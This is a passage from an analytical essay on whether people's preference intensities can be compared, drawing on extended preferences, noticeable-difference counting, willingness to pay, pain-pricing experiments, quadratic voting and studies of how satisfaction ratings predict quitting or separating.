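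Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that evidence supports the assumption even for people who are exactly alike. If two people behave identically, the theory that their preferences are equally strong and the theory that they are not explain the behaviour equally well, because how one person's preference compares with another's has no effect on what either does. This seems right about explanation, but Harsanyi's objection to assuming hidden differences between such people still stands.

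Building personas from demographic profiles involves a similar assumption. Two citizens with the same profile get the same prompt, so the model gives them the same preferences, apart from random variation. Harsanyi meant to include every cause that matters, but the profiles in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly contain only a few demographic facts and a party. Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest that people who share such a profile can still use a rating scale very differently. Presumably they often want different things too. A longer profile would help with both problems, but even a complete one would leave k(r) unknown.

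### Preferring to be one person or another

To link Ana and Ben, we could ask someone whether they would rather be Ana, with Ana's tastes, under outcome A, or Ben, with Ben's tastes, under outcome B. Philosophers call preferences of this kind extended preferences. If an evaluator has them over gambles too, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method yields one utility function for Ana's and Ben's positions together. Suppose the evaluator has an even chance of becoming either of them. They will prefer A to B if

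½·V(A, Ana) + ½·V(A, Ben) > ½·V(B, Ana) + ½·V(B, Ben),

which is true exactly when A has the larger total. The evaluator's gambles therefore fix an exchange rate between Ana and Ben.

Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense even if nobody could become Ben. Somebody can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that they will stay sick. But evaluators disagree. Harsanyi thought that they would all agree if the description of each life included the causes of that person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman borrow a counterexample from Broome. Olga, who values intellectual achievement, would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes, and the upbringing that produced them, than a banker with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil, who values high earnings, would rather be the banker. Describing the lives more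 fully doesn't remove the disagreement, because Olga and Neil still judge both lives by the values that their own histories gave them.

Somebody then has to combine the conflicting extended preferences into one ranking, and the result can be incoherent. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer outcome x to outcome y for themselves. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana under y than Ben under x, and would also rather be Ben under y than Ana under x. If the ranking respects what each person prefers for their own life, as well as every unanimous extended preference, it has to put

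(x, Ana) > (y, Ana) > (x, Ben) > (y, Ben) > (x, Ana),

and Ana under x comes out better than herself. This is possible only because Ana disagrees with Ben about which outcome is better for Ben, and he disagrees with her about which is better for Ana.

Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of dealing with such disagreements has a serious cost. They call this a trilemma for anyone who wants to base well-being on preferences:

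- If a theorist accepts that rational people can disagree in this way, the combined ranking will sometimes overrule what people want for their own lives. Olga might prefer that, if she had a banker's tastes, she would live as an academic anyway.
- A theorist could require instead that rational people never prefer a life that is worse. If they can still disagree about everything else, any disagreement means that neither life is better and that the two aren't equally good either. In a country of millions, someone will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so hardly any comparisons remain.
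- A stricter theorist could require rational preferences to match the facts about which lives are better exactly. Everyone rational then agrees, but the theory goes in a circle. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life. What Robert would prefer if he were rational could also depend on whether Sarah exists.

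The trilemma matters less to a designer who doesn't claim to have discovered how well off people are. She could ask a panel for its extended preferences and use the exchange rate they imply, as long as she presents that rate as the panel's judgement. She would then be making the ethical decision when she chose the panel.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that the strength of a desire might instead be a basic fact, comparable between people but not derived from anyone's ranking. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, likewise argues that the solution is to distinguish preferences from desires. If they are right, Ana could want something more than Ben does, but we still couldn't tell from their gambles.

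### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. We could then use that increase as a natural unit, and count the steps in a series of outcomes from B to A, each only just noticeably better for Ana than the one before. If Ana prefers A by four steps and Ben prefers B by seven, the total favors B by three steps. Fechner had also counted just noticeable differences, but to compare sensations within one person.

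Later economists derived Edgeworth's unit from principles that look more modest. Yew-Kwang Ng began with the principle that society should prefer a change if at least half of the people notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off. Each unnoticed loss could be almost a full step, so a noticeable gain to one person has to outweigh a loss of nearly one step to another. It follows that a step counts equally for everyone.

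Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa obtained a similar result by letting society have a threshold of its own. Suppose person i notices a change only if it alters their utility by more than δᵢ. Society adds up people's utilities with weights λᵢ, and registers a change only if the total moves by more than 1. If a change affects only one person, society must register it exactly when that person notices it. Then λᵢ·δᵢ = 1, so

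λᵢ = 1/δᵢ.

The requirement assumes that one noticeable step is worth as much to Ana as to Ben, although it sounds like ordinary respect for each person's preferences.

That assumption confuses how finely people discriminate with how much they care. A sommelier may distinguish forty grades of wine between awful and superb, and a casual drinker only five. If we count steps, the difference between an awful bottle and a superb one counts eight times as much for the sommelier, although the casual drinker may enjoy the superb one just as much. Taking a wine course would give the casual drinker's preferences more weight. Stevens's experiments on loudness suggested that even one person's steps may not be equal.

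Researchers would have to find the steps from choices that waver, which creates another problem. If noticing a difference means picking the better option three times in four, then in Gölz and colleagues' model, where β is how sharply choices follow utilities, one step is

Δu = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.1 / β.

Counting steps therefore multiplies each person's utilities by their β. Someone who answers carefully gets more weight than someone who is bored or tired, even if they care equally about the outcomes.

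### Checking ratings against the same person's gambles

Gambles are more useful for checking one person's ratings, because the unknown unit cancels out. If Ana's ratings follow a straight line, r = a + b·u, her point of indifference between B and the gamble on A and C must be

p = [r(B) − r(C)] / [r(A) − r(C)].

Ana rated A at 80 and B at 60. If she rates C at 20, linear ratings would make her indifferent at a 40/60, or about 67%, chance of A, but she required 75%. Her preference for A over B is therefore a quarter of the distance from C to A, rather than the third her ratings imply. If we keep C at 20 and A at 80, B belongs at 65, and her preference for A over B is 15 points instead of 20. Ben rated A at 40 and B at 50. If he rates C at 0, linear ratings would make him indifferent at a 40/50, or 80%, chance of B, which matches his actual point of indifference.

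Unlike calibration questions, this test can detect a curve that everyone shares. In the earlier example of such a curve, everyone's rating was ten times the square root of the outcome's utility. Suppose both people in that example also rate C at 0.

| Ratings of A and B | Gamble | Indifferent at, if ratings were linear | Actually indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 80 | B for certain, or a chance of A | 89% | 79% |
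| 10 and 25 | A for certain, or a chance of B | 40% | 16% |

Both people fail by a wide margin.

If Ana's ratings fail the test, they may be curved, or she may be cautious about risk, in which case Bernoulli's hypothesis is false for her and her ratings may be fine. Real people also tend to violate the axioms by giving certainty extra weight, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Offering Ana two gambles, neither with a guaranteed outcome, would reduce that problem. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, since her ratings and her attitude to risk could be curved in the same way. And nobody can actually offer her a 75% chance of a national carbon tax, so for outcomes like that the researcher has to rely on what she says she would choose.

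But if Ana's gambles are consistent across many outcomes and Bernoulli's hypothesis is true of her, the researcher can use her gambles to rescale her ratings so that equal differences in rating represent equal differences in strength of preference. The researcher can do the same for Ben. Only the ratio of Ben's unit to Ana's is then unknown. Finding it requires an external anchor that their gambles don't supply, such as the value each of them places on a common good.

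## Willingness to pay and other common units

Money is the most familiar good that could serve as this anchor. Ana and Ben both use dollars every day, so they know what $200 is without having to imagine a stranger's life. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for an outcome, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with one. Suppose Ana would pay up to $200 to have A instead of B, and Ben would pay up to $400 to have B instead of A. If we add up the dollars, B wins by $200.

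### What a price measures

Economists call the utility that someone gets from one more dollar their marginal utility of money. Call it m, and assume for now that it stays constant over the sums involved. At the highest price P that Ana would pay, giving up the money matters to her exactly as much as getting A instead of B. So m·P = u(A) − u(B), and

P = [u(A) − u(B)] / m.

The amount a person would pay for an option is the intensity of her preference divided by how much a dollar matters to her. For example, Ana would pay $200 for A, and Ben would pay $400 for B. If a dollar matters three times as much to Ana as to Ben, her $200 represents as much utility as $600 of his, and A wins by 600 to 400. A wins whenever a dollar matters more than twice as much to her as to him.

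A price depends on 1/m in the same way that a gap between ratings depends on the stretcher. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by k, including the utility she gets from money, her price is still $200. The price measures how much she wants A compared with whatever else the money would buy. To compare her with Ben, we need the bridging assumption that a dollar matters equally to both of them, or some other way of finding the ratio.

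Income gives a rough idea of that ratio, since an extra dollar presumably matters less to someone who already has plenty. *Willingness to pay for health care services in common cold, retinal detachment* (Yasunaga, Ide and colleagues, 2006), a Japanese internet survey of 795 people, found that respondents would pay an average of $2,233 to treat a detached retina and $8,976 to treat a heart attack. Those with low incomes would pay less for both, presumably because they had less to spend rather than because they minded the illnesses less. Respondents would pay about $30 to treat a cold, regardless of income. *Preferences for health outcomes associated with Group A Streptococcal disease and vaccination* found a similar pattern. Parents with higher incomes would pay more to avoid the most severe illnesses (correlations of about 0.29), but not to avoid mild ones such as strep throat. The formula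 predicts that richer people would pay more to avoid mild illnesses too. Perhaps people think of a usual price when the sum is small and consider their budget only when it is large.

With large sums, m changes as the person pays. Suppose someone's utility from money is the natural logarithm of their wealth w, and an outcome would give them g more units of utility. The most they would pay for it, P, and the least they would accept to go without it, Q, are

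P = w·(1 − e^−g),  Q = w·(e^g − 1).

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept are both proportional to wealth. If g = 0.01, someone with $20,000 would pay $199 for the outcome, and someone with $200,000 and an equally strong preference would pay $1,990. At g = 1, a person would pay 63% of their wealth to get the outcome but would want 172% of it to go without. Wealth limits what a person can pay but not what they can ask for.

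This formula makes the two prices nearly equal for small sums, but people often give different answers. *Gaining or losing* compares what people would pay for a primary care service with what they would accept as compensation for losing it. The typical payment was only €10, yet among the 570 people with a usable ratio, willingness to accept averaged 1.66 times willingness to pay. The median ratio was 1, so a minority of about a third produced the gap. A researcher who asks Ana what she would pay for a change and Ben what he would accept to put up with it may therefore favor Ben, even if a dollar matters equally to both.

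### Pricing a painful stimulus

The best evidence that prices can improve on ratings comes from experiments on pain. Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, ran three preregistered experiments with 330 healthy volunteers in Zurich. Each participant received one painful stimulus on the forearm and judged it in five ways. The researchers assigned participants at random to more or less pain:

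- In the electrical study (109 people), one group received a series of pulses at 10 volts and the other at 5 volts.
- In the heat study (115 people), the stimulus lasted five seconds, at 50°C for one group and 48°C for the other.
- In the analgesic study (106 people), everyone received the 50°C stimulus, after half an hour under either a numbing cream or an identical-looking placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had which cream.

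Participants first rated the pain on three standard scales: a number from 0 to 10, a mark on an unlabelled line, and a mark on the general labelled magnitude scale, which taste researchers also use. They then completed the new measure, a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs with no further pain and a larger sum with the same stimulus again. Someone who refuses 12.50, 15 and 17.50 francs but accepts 20 has priced the stimulus at 20 − 10 = 10 francs. Participants went through the choices twice, once as an ordered list that enforced consistent answers and once in random order, one at a time.

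At the end, a computer picked one of these choices and the researchers carried it out, with real money and, if the participant had chosen it, real pain. Participants knew this from the start. Naming a false price could only leave them with an option they liked less, so they had a reason to choose honestly, which a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't provide. (A persona has no arm to hurt and no money to gain.)

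The table gives the effect sizes that the researchers report. Each is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is positive if the group given the stronger stimulus, or the placebo, reported more pain.

| Measure | Electrical | Heat | Analgesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Unlabelled line | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Labelled magnitude scale | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
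| Price, ordered list | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Price, random order | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.70 |

These figures may understate the advantage of prices. The reported means and standard errors imply that the researchers divided the difference between the group means by the standard deviation of both groups together. That standard deviation grows with the difference itself, which keeps the result below about 2. Dividing by the more usual within-group standard deviation would give roughly 3.3 to 4.7 for the ordered list and hardly change the figures for the ratings.

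In the analgesic study, ratings and prices put the two groups' pain in opposite orders. On the numerical scale, converted to run from 0 to 100, people with the numbing cream rated their pain at 67 on average, and people with the placebo rated theirs at 56. But the numbing-cream group asked for only about 5 francs to repeat the experience, while the placebo group asked for about 21. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that participants expected a real painkiller to remove the pain completely. When it still hurt, nearly everyone with the numbing cream concluded that they had the placebo, and they may have exaggerated their ratings as a result. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The order of the tasks could also have mattered, because everyone gave their ratings before their prices.

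### Telling groups apart and comparing individuals

Garagnani and colleagues describe their measure as comparable across individuals. The experiments show that it distinguishes randomly assigned groups much better than ratings do, which doesn't establish that it is comparable between individuals. If dᵢ is how much person i minds the stimulus and mᵢ is their marginal utility of money, their price is dᵢ/mᵢ. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mixture of rich and poor, and of sensitive and insensitive people, so a large difference between the average prices must come from the stimulus or the cream. A drug trial needs to detect this kind of difference, and it can do so without knowing anyone's mᵢ.

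Two participants who both ask for 15 francs may still be in very different amounts of pain. If a franc matters three times as much to one of them, that person minds the stimulus three times as much. A measure that separated the groups perfectly would not make individuals comparable either. In the heat study, a thermometer on the heating device would have separated the groups without error, because it would have read 50°C for one and 48°C for the other. But within each group, it would have given the same reading for a person in agony and a person who barely noticed the heat.

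A better argument for comparability is that people in the same group named similar prices. In the electrical study, prices from the ordered list had a standard deviation of only about 3 francs within each group, and the group averages were 5.6 and 16.4 francs. If some participants minded the shock five times as much as others, or valued money five times as much, we would expect a much wider spread, unless the two differences cancelled out.

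But people can also agree because they share an idea of how much a small laboratory shock should pay, or because the list suggests an amount. In *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, researchers offered one group up to $5 for electric shocks and another up to $10, and people who saw the wider range asked for more. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009) found that what people paid for pain relief depended strongly on the other pains they had just experienced and the cash they had in hand, but not on their overall wealth. The list could explain some of the agreement within each Zurich group, but not the difference between the groups, since both saw the same list.

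The researchers found that controlling for income made no difference to their results. This control tests whether income helps predict which group a participant was in, which random assignment should prevent, rather than whether income affects the price a person names. Most participants were students, many of whom reported no income, so there wasn't much useful variation. One of the researchers, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, acknowledges in Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* that people will still put different prices on the same pain. He recommends the method for clinical trials because they assign participants at random. Citizens' political preferences aren't randomly assigned, and the people who want A may well be poorer than those who want B.

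### A common unit as a transfer

Economic models often avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's utility has the form

uᵢ = vᵢ(policy) + moneyᵢ,

which economists call quasilinear. Another dollar then raises anybody's utility by 1, however rich they are and whichever policy is in force. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise this idea by replacing the dollar with any transfer that turns one state of society into another. Write φₜ(x) for the state that results from adding t units of the transfer to state x. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding t units and then s more must have the same result as adding t + s at once. The transfer is a common unit if, for every person i and every state x where it is feasible,

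uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t.

Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities interpersonally comparable if such a unit exists. Suppose utilities are comparable in this sense, and a planner uses only comparisons of utility differences, treats everyone alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions. Caradonna and Raines prove that this planner must rank outcomes by total utility. Earlier work usually assumed that units were comparable across people, whereas here the common unit justifies that assumption.

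A common unit can't exist if, in some state, no change would make everybody better off. Ana and Ben disagree about A and B, so their unit has to come from something they both want. Money would do, but it can supply more than one unit. Let q be 1 under A and 0 under B, and treat the two outcomes as points in a continuous range of policies, as the theory requires. These utilities fit the prices that Ana and Ben named:

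u(Ana) = 200·q + money(Ana),  u(Ben) = −400·q + money(Ben).

Giving Ana and Ben t dollars each raises both utilities by t, so a dollar each is a common unit, and B wins by 400 to 200. Multiplying Ana's utility by 3 doesn't change any of her choices. The two utilities still have a common unit, because giving Ana t/3 dollars and Ben t dollars now raises both by t, but in that unit A wins by 600 to 400. Both pairs of utilities meet the definition, which gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

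Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may be admissible and may lead to different policy rankings, and that choosing between them requires further economic or ethical considerations. They write that their theory is "not a positive theory of utility" and that they don't claim to capture what individuals feel. A planner can use the theory to determine when it is consistent to treat utilities as sharing a unit.

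Gambles provide another example. Suppose each policy gives everyone the same lottery over prizes of $0, $50 and $100. Everyone's utility is 0 for $0 and 1 for $100. A practically certain $50 is worth 0.9 to Ana, who is cautious, and 0.2 to Ben, who likes risk. One possible unit is a fixed amount of probability moved from the worst prize to the best. With this unit, the planner adds the utilities, as the zero-one rule would, and prefers $50 for each person (0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0). Another possible unit multiplies the chance of every prize above the worst by the same factor. With this unit, the planner has to multiply the utilities, or equivalently add their logarithms, and prefers the gamble (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) to the $50 (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Caradonna and Raines prove that, for sufficiently varied groups of people, every admissible unit for such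 gambles is a shift of probability, a proportional change or a mixture of the two.

### When money metrics have no common unit

Economists also measure welfare with money metrics. A person's money metric is what it would cost them, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. This puts everyone's welfare in dollars at the same prices, but Caradonna and Raines show that these amounts may still lack a common unit.

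Their example has three households and two goods that each cost $1. The households have $1, $1 and $2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their money on the first good. The reference prices are $2 for the first good and $1 for the second. If each household consumes one unit of each good, any small change to that bundle alters their three money metrics by amounts Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ that satisfy

6Δ₁ − 9Δ₂ + 4Δ₃ = 0.

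If the change raised all three households' money metrics by the same amount t, then 6t − 9t + 4t = 0, which gives t = 0. So no change can raise all three by the same positive amount, and there is no common unit.

The logarithms of the money metrics have a common unit, which is an equal proportional increase in consumption. The choice between the money metrics and their logarithms affects which of two small taxes a planner prefers. To a first approximation, each tax raises $1 of revenue and costs the households $1 in total.

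| How the planner counts losses | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars at current prices | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Money metrics | 1.55 | 1.31 | Second good |
| Logarithms of money metrics | 0.65 | 0.88 | First good |

The money metrics give extra weight to households that prefer the first good, because its reference price is twice its current price. The logarithms count a 1% loss equally for every household, so a dollar lost by the richest household counts half as much as a dollar lost by either of the others. Since the richest household spends most of its money on the first good, taxing that good does less damage by this measure. The example shows that measuring every household's welfare in dollars at the same prices is not enough to make the amounts comparable, but it doesn't show that everyone minds a 1% loss equally.

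### Weighting dollars by income

Counting a dollar for less if its owner is richer is a standard proposal in cost-benefit analysis. A common formula for the weight on person i's dollars is

weightᵢ = (yᵢ / y_median)^−ε,

where y is income and ε, the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how quickly a dollar matters less as income rises. At ε = 1, doubling somebody's income halves the weight of each of their dollars. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) makes the case for such weights, on the grounds that a dollar's worth of impact should represent the same utility whatever the person's income. As *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains, the United States government added them as an option in its 2023 guidance on analysing regulations, known as Circular A-4. The government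 rescinded that guidance in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

Suppose Ana earns $50,000 and Ben earns $90,000. Whether A or B wins then depends on ε. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* lists estimates of ε from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0, but for comparing present with future consumption, not rich people with poor ones. If ε is 1.0, each of Ana's dollars counts as much as 1.8 of Ben's, so her $200 counts as $360 and B wins. Her $200 counts as $429 if ε is 1.3 and $483 if it is 1.5, so A wins in both cases.

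Layard and colleagues (2008) derived the estimate of 1.3 from people's ratings of their own happiness, so the problem of reporting functions arises again. If an extra dollar raises rich people's ratings less than poor people's, the dollar may matter less to rich people, or the same gain in happiness may raise ratings less near the top of the scale, where rich people's ratings tend to be.

Even the correct ε would describe only how the value of a dollar changes with income. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* points out that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function. Under this bridging assumption, two people with the same income get the same m. But a student with wealthy parents may hardly notice a loss of $200 that would leave a parent on the same income unable to pay the rent. Someone who feels everything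 twice as strongly as others with the same income would also have twice their m, and the formula would not reflect the difference.

For comparing intensities, the assumption is still better than treating all dollars alike, because it corrects for a difference that almost certainly exists. It might also be a reasonable ethical rule for a government that would rather not assess how sensitive each citizen is.

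### Hours and effort

Preferences can also be measured in time. A researcher could ask how many hours of dull work Ana would do to get A, and how many Ben would do to get B. The bridging assumption is that an hour matters equally to both. Time seems fairer than money because everybody has 24 hours in a day, but the assumption is doubtful when comparing a retired person with a single parent who has two jobs. *Preferences for health outcomes associated with Group A Streptococcal disease and vaccination* values illnesses in time as well as in money, and it relies on the same assumption.

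Changing from dollars to hours can reverse a result without any change in what people want. Suppose Ana would pay $200 for A and Ben would pay $400 for B, so B wins in dollars. Ana earns $20 an hour, Ben earns $60, and both can work slightly more or less as they please. Ana would then give up the pay from 10 hours of work for A, while Ben would give up the pay from only 6 hours and 40 minutes for B, so A wins in hours. If an hour matters equally to both, a dollar matters three times as much to Ana, because she has to work three times as long to earn it.

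Using effort as the common unit assumes that a given task is equally hard for everyone. Squeezing a handle a hundred times is easy for some people and painful for others, and a fluent writer can write a letter to a senator in a few minutes. A researcher could adjust the task to each person's ability, for instance by asking for half of their strongest squeeze. That would assume that half of one person's maximum feels as hard as half of another's, which is much like assuming that the top of a rating scale represents the same intensity for everyone.

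### Vote budgets

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes on an issue for a total price equal to the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people buy votes until the next one is not worth its price, and someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) summarises Lalley and Weyl's (2018) finding that, if voters pay with money and agree on the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, only quadratic pricing leads to the utilitarian outcome. This finding assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If a dollar is worth less to rich people, they buy more votes for the same strength of preference.

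Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth but puts another assumption in its place. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and believes that a vote is equally likely to matter on every issue. If Δₖ is how strongly they feel about issue k, their best number of votes on it is

vₖ = 10·Δₖ / √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …).

Multiplying all of someone's intensities by k changes none of their votes, because k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The bridging assumption is that the square root in this formula, which measures how much the person cares about all the issues on the ballot together, is the same for everyone.

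Suppose that, in a common unit, Ana prefers A by 20 and cares about nothing else on the ballot. Ben prefers B by 30 and cares about another issue by 40. Ana uses all 100 of her credits to cast 10 votes for A. Ben casts 6 votes for B and 8 on the other issue, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. A wins by 10 to 6, although Ben's preference is stronger. Whoever chooses the issues on the ballot therefore affects how much weight each person gets on each issue.

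Vote budgets can nevertheless improve on ordinary opinion questions. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, such as gun control and a $15 minimum wage. Each respondent was randomly assigned to do one of three things: say how strongly they favored or opposed each policy, say this and also how important the policy was to them personally, or distribute 100 credits under quadratic voting. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some also had the chance to write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

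Votes predicted donations better than the ordinary answers did. In the second round, the relationship between votes and behavior was at least twice as strong on all four measures, but the smaller sample made these estimates less certain. The researchers also could not rule out that adding the question about importance works as well as quadratic voting. Most of the benefit seems to come from separating people who would otherwise all have chosen the strongest answer. For example, many respondents said they strongly favored gun control, but those who gave nothing to the campaign tended to buy fewer votes. Quadratic voting was more demanding, and 6% of respondents dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods.

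Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two respondents who each spend 9 credits on a proposal care about it equally. The donations can't show whether they do, because giving up $50 of the prize is a larger sacrifice for some respondents than for others.

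## Later behaviour and response times

Leaving a job or a partner is usually a much larger sacrifice than donating $50 or writing to a senator, and people do it without prompting from a researcher. If ratings predict these decisions, they must contain some information about how people feel.

### Ratings and departures

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from annual surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany (1984–2018), the United Kingdom (1996–2020) and Australia (2001–2020). Respondents rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health, mostly from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in the UK. The researchers checked who had changed jobs, moved, separated or been to hospital by the following year. About 10% of respondents changed jobs in a typical year,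 and 1–2% separated.

Kaiser and Oswald compared how well these events could be predicted from a single rating and from a long list of facts, including income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. Each pair in the table gives the share of the variation explained by the model with the rating, then the share explained by the model with the facts.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
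|---|---|---|---|
| Moving home | 0.091, 0.089 | 0.177, 0.173 | 0.195, 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154, 0.151 | 0.192, 0.180 | 0.193, 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103, 0.090 | 0.044, 0.020 | 0.200, 0.186 |
| Going to hospital | 0.135, 0.132 | 0.162, 0.165 | 0.127, 0.129 |

The rating did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, but mostly by very little. Both models also adjusted for age, survey year and each person's average, which may account for much of every figure. Kaiser and Oswald accept that nine out of twelve is not a decisive margin, but they are more impressed that one number without a unit did about as well as a set of objective facts.

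The chance of leaving fell steadily as ratings rose. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 2 out of 7 had a 25% chance of quitting, compared with 10% for those who rated it 6. That is an average fall of about 4 percentage points for each extra rating point. The article says these were the chances of quitting within the next quarter, but the surveys were yearly.

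The relation was close to a straight line in most cases, although the chance of leaving tended to fall faster near the bottom of the scale than near the top. British separations clearly did not follow a straight line. Allowing for curves improved the predictions only a little, especially in the range where most people answer (7 to 10 in Germany and Australia, 4 to 7 in the UK).

### What a nearly straight line can show

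Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call this unwarranted, because a number can predict something without measuring anything. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought probably predicts arthritis, since both go with age, but it isn't a measure of health. This comparison is a little unfair, because being unhappy in a job is an obvious reason to quit, while buying records doesn't cause arthritis. Their other example is harder to answer. If you stack identical blocks, the weight of the stack rises in a straight line with its height, yet a balance and a ruler measure different things.

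A straight-line relationship between ratings and departures also doesn't show that equal steps in rating reflect equal steps in satisfaction. Suppose people's ratings rise with the square root of their satisfaction, and their chance of leaving falls with that same square root. Plotting the chance of leaving against ratings will give a straight line, although both are curved when plotted against satisfaction. In their model, Kaiser and Oswald assume only that people become less likely to leave as they become more satisfied. Under that assumption, the results support the order of the ratings more than the spacing between them.

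The line is also an average over people. If the chance of leaving falls by 2 percentage points per rating point for half the population and by 6 for the other half, the average line falls by 4 and can still be straight. We would expect slopes to differ like this if people differ in their stretchers, since each point covers a larger difference in feeling for someone who uses little of the scale. We can hardly estimate one person's slope, because at a rate of 10% a year people change jobs about once a decade. The main analysis also compares people with their own averages, so it can't show whether Ana's 4 means the same as Ben's 4.

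### Why equally satisfied people may leave at different rates

A simple model says that a person leaves when the gain from leaving, g, exceeds the cost, c. The cost might include a lost pension, the expense of moving or a custody dispute. For any positive k,

k·g > k·c exactly when g > c.

If Ana feels everything k times as strongly as Ben, including the drawbacks of leaving, the two will still leave in the same circumstances. Their departure rates are therefore consistent with any intensity, as their ratings are.

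To see what a difference in departure rates could mean, suppose that each year a worker has a chance q of receiving one outside offer, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The current job is worth s to them, and they accept the offer if it is better by more than c. Their chance of leaving is

P = q·(100 − s − c) / 100.

All the groups in the table rate their jobs 4 out of 7.

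| Group | Value of the job | Cost of leaving | Range of offers | Chance of an offer | Leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 | 30 | 0–100 | 50% | 10% |
| More generous raters | 30 | 30 | 0–100 | 50% | 20% |
| Lower cost of leaving | 50 | 10 | 0–100 | 50% | 20% |
| More opportunities | 50 | 30 | 0–100 | 100% | 20% |
| Everything felt twice as strongly | 100 | 60 | 0–200 | 50% | 10% |

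Three groups leave twice as often as the comparison group, but only one of them, the generous raters, uses the scale differently. Someone who treated departures as a direct measure of dissatisfaction would wrongly conclude that all three groups were less satisfied than their ratings suggested.

Extra data could separate most of these explanations. If researchers recorded job offers as well as departures, they would find that the group with more opportunities accepts 20% of its offers, the same as the comparison group, while the generous raters and the group with lower costs both accept 40%. Researchers could tell those two apart if the cost of leaving changed. For example, if a scheme covered the entire cost, the generous raters would accept 70% of offers, while the low-cost group and the comparison group would accept 50%. Calibration questions could also help identify the generous raters.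 None of this would distinguish the last group from the comparison group, because doubling everything leaves every acceptance rate the same.

Departures could still give the ratio between two groups' stretchers if we were willing to assume that their opportunities mattered equally to them. With the reporting function r = a + b·s, each extra rating point stands for 1/b units of satisfaction, so the chance of leaving falls by

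q / (b·R)

per point, where R is the width of the range of offers (100 for most of the groups above). The cost of leaving affects how often people leave, but not this slope. If the chance falls by 4 percentage points per rating point in one group and by 8 in another, and q and R are the same in both, the second group's stretcher is half the first's. Researchers could measure q by recording offers. But R is an amount of utility, so treating it as equal across groups is a bridging assumption.

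Kaiser and Oswald report that Australians appeared more satisfied with their jobs than Germans on the same scale. Yet the chart of job changes goes up to 60% for Australia and 30% for Germany, which suggests that Australians left more often at the same rating. Australians may rate more generously, or it may be easier to change jobs in Australia. Kaiser and Oswald decline to compare the predictive power of ratings between countries because housing markets, labour markets and divorce laws differ. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* (2022), Kaiser suggests looking next at whether the link between ratings and actions differs between men and women or between age groups. Any difference might also reflect how hard it is for each group to act and what opportunities it has.

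### Bond and Lang's objection

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, a few answer options might not be enough to tell which group is happier on average, because each answer covers a range of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019) make this objection in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. The following example comes from their 2014 draft, with the groups renamed North and South.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
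|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| South | 19% | 53% | 28% |

Suppose everyone puts the boundary between the first two answers at 0 and the one between the last two at 1. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, South looks happier, with an average of 0.60 versus 0.50 in North. But South also has a larger standard deviation (0.68 versus 0.59), so its unhappiest people are worse off than North's.

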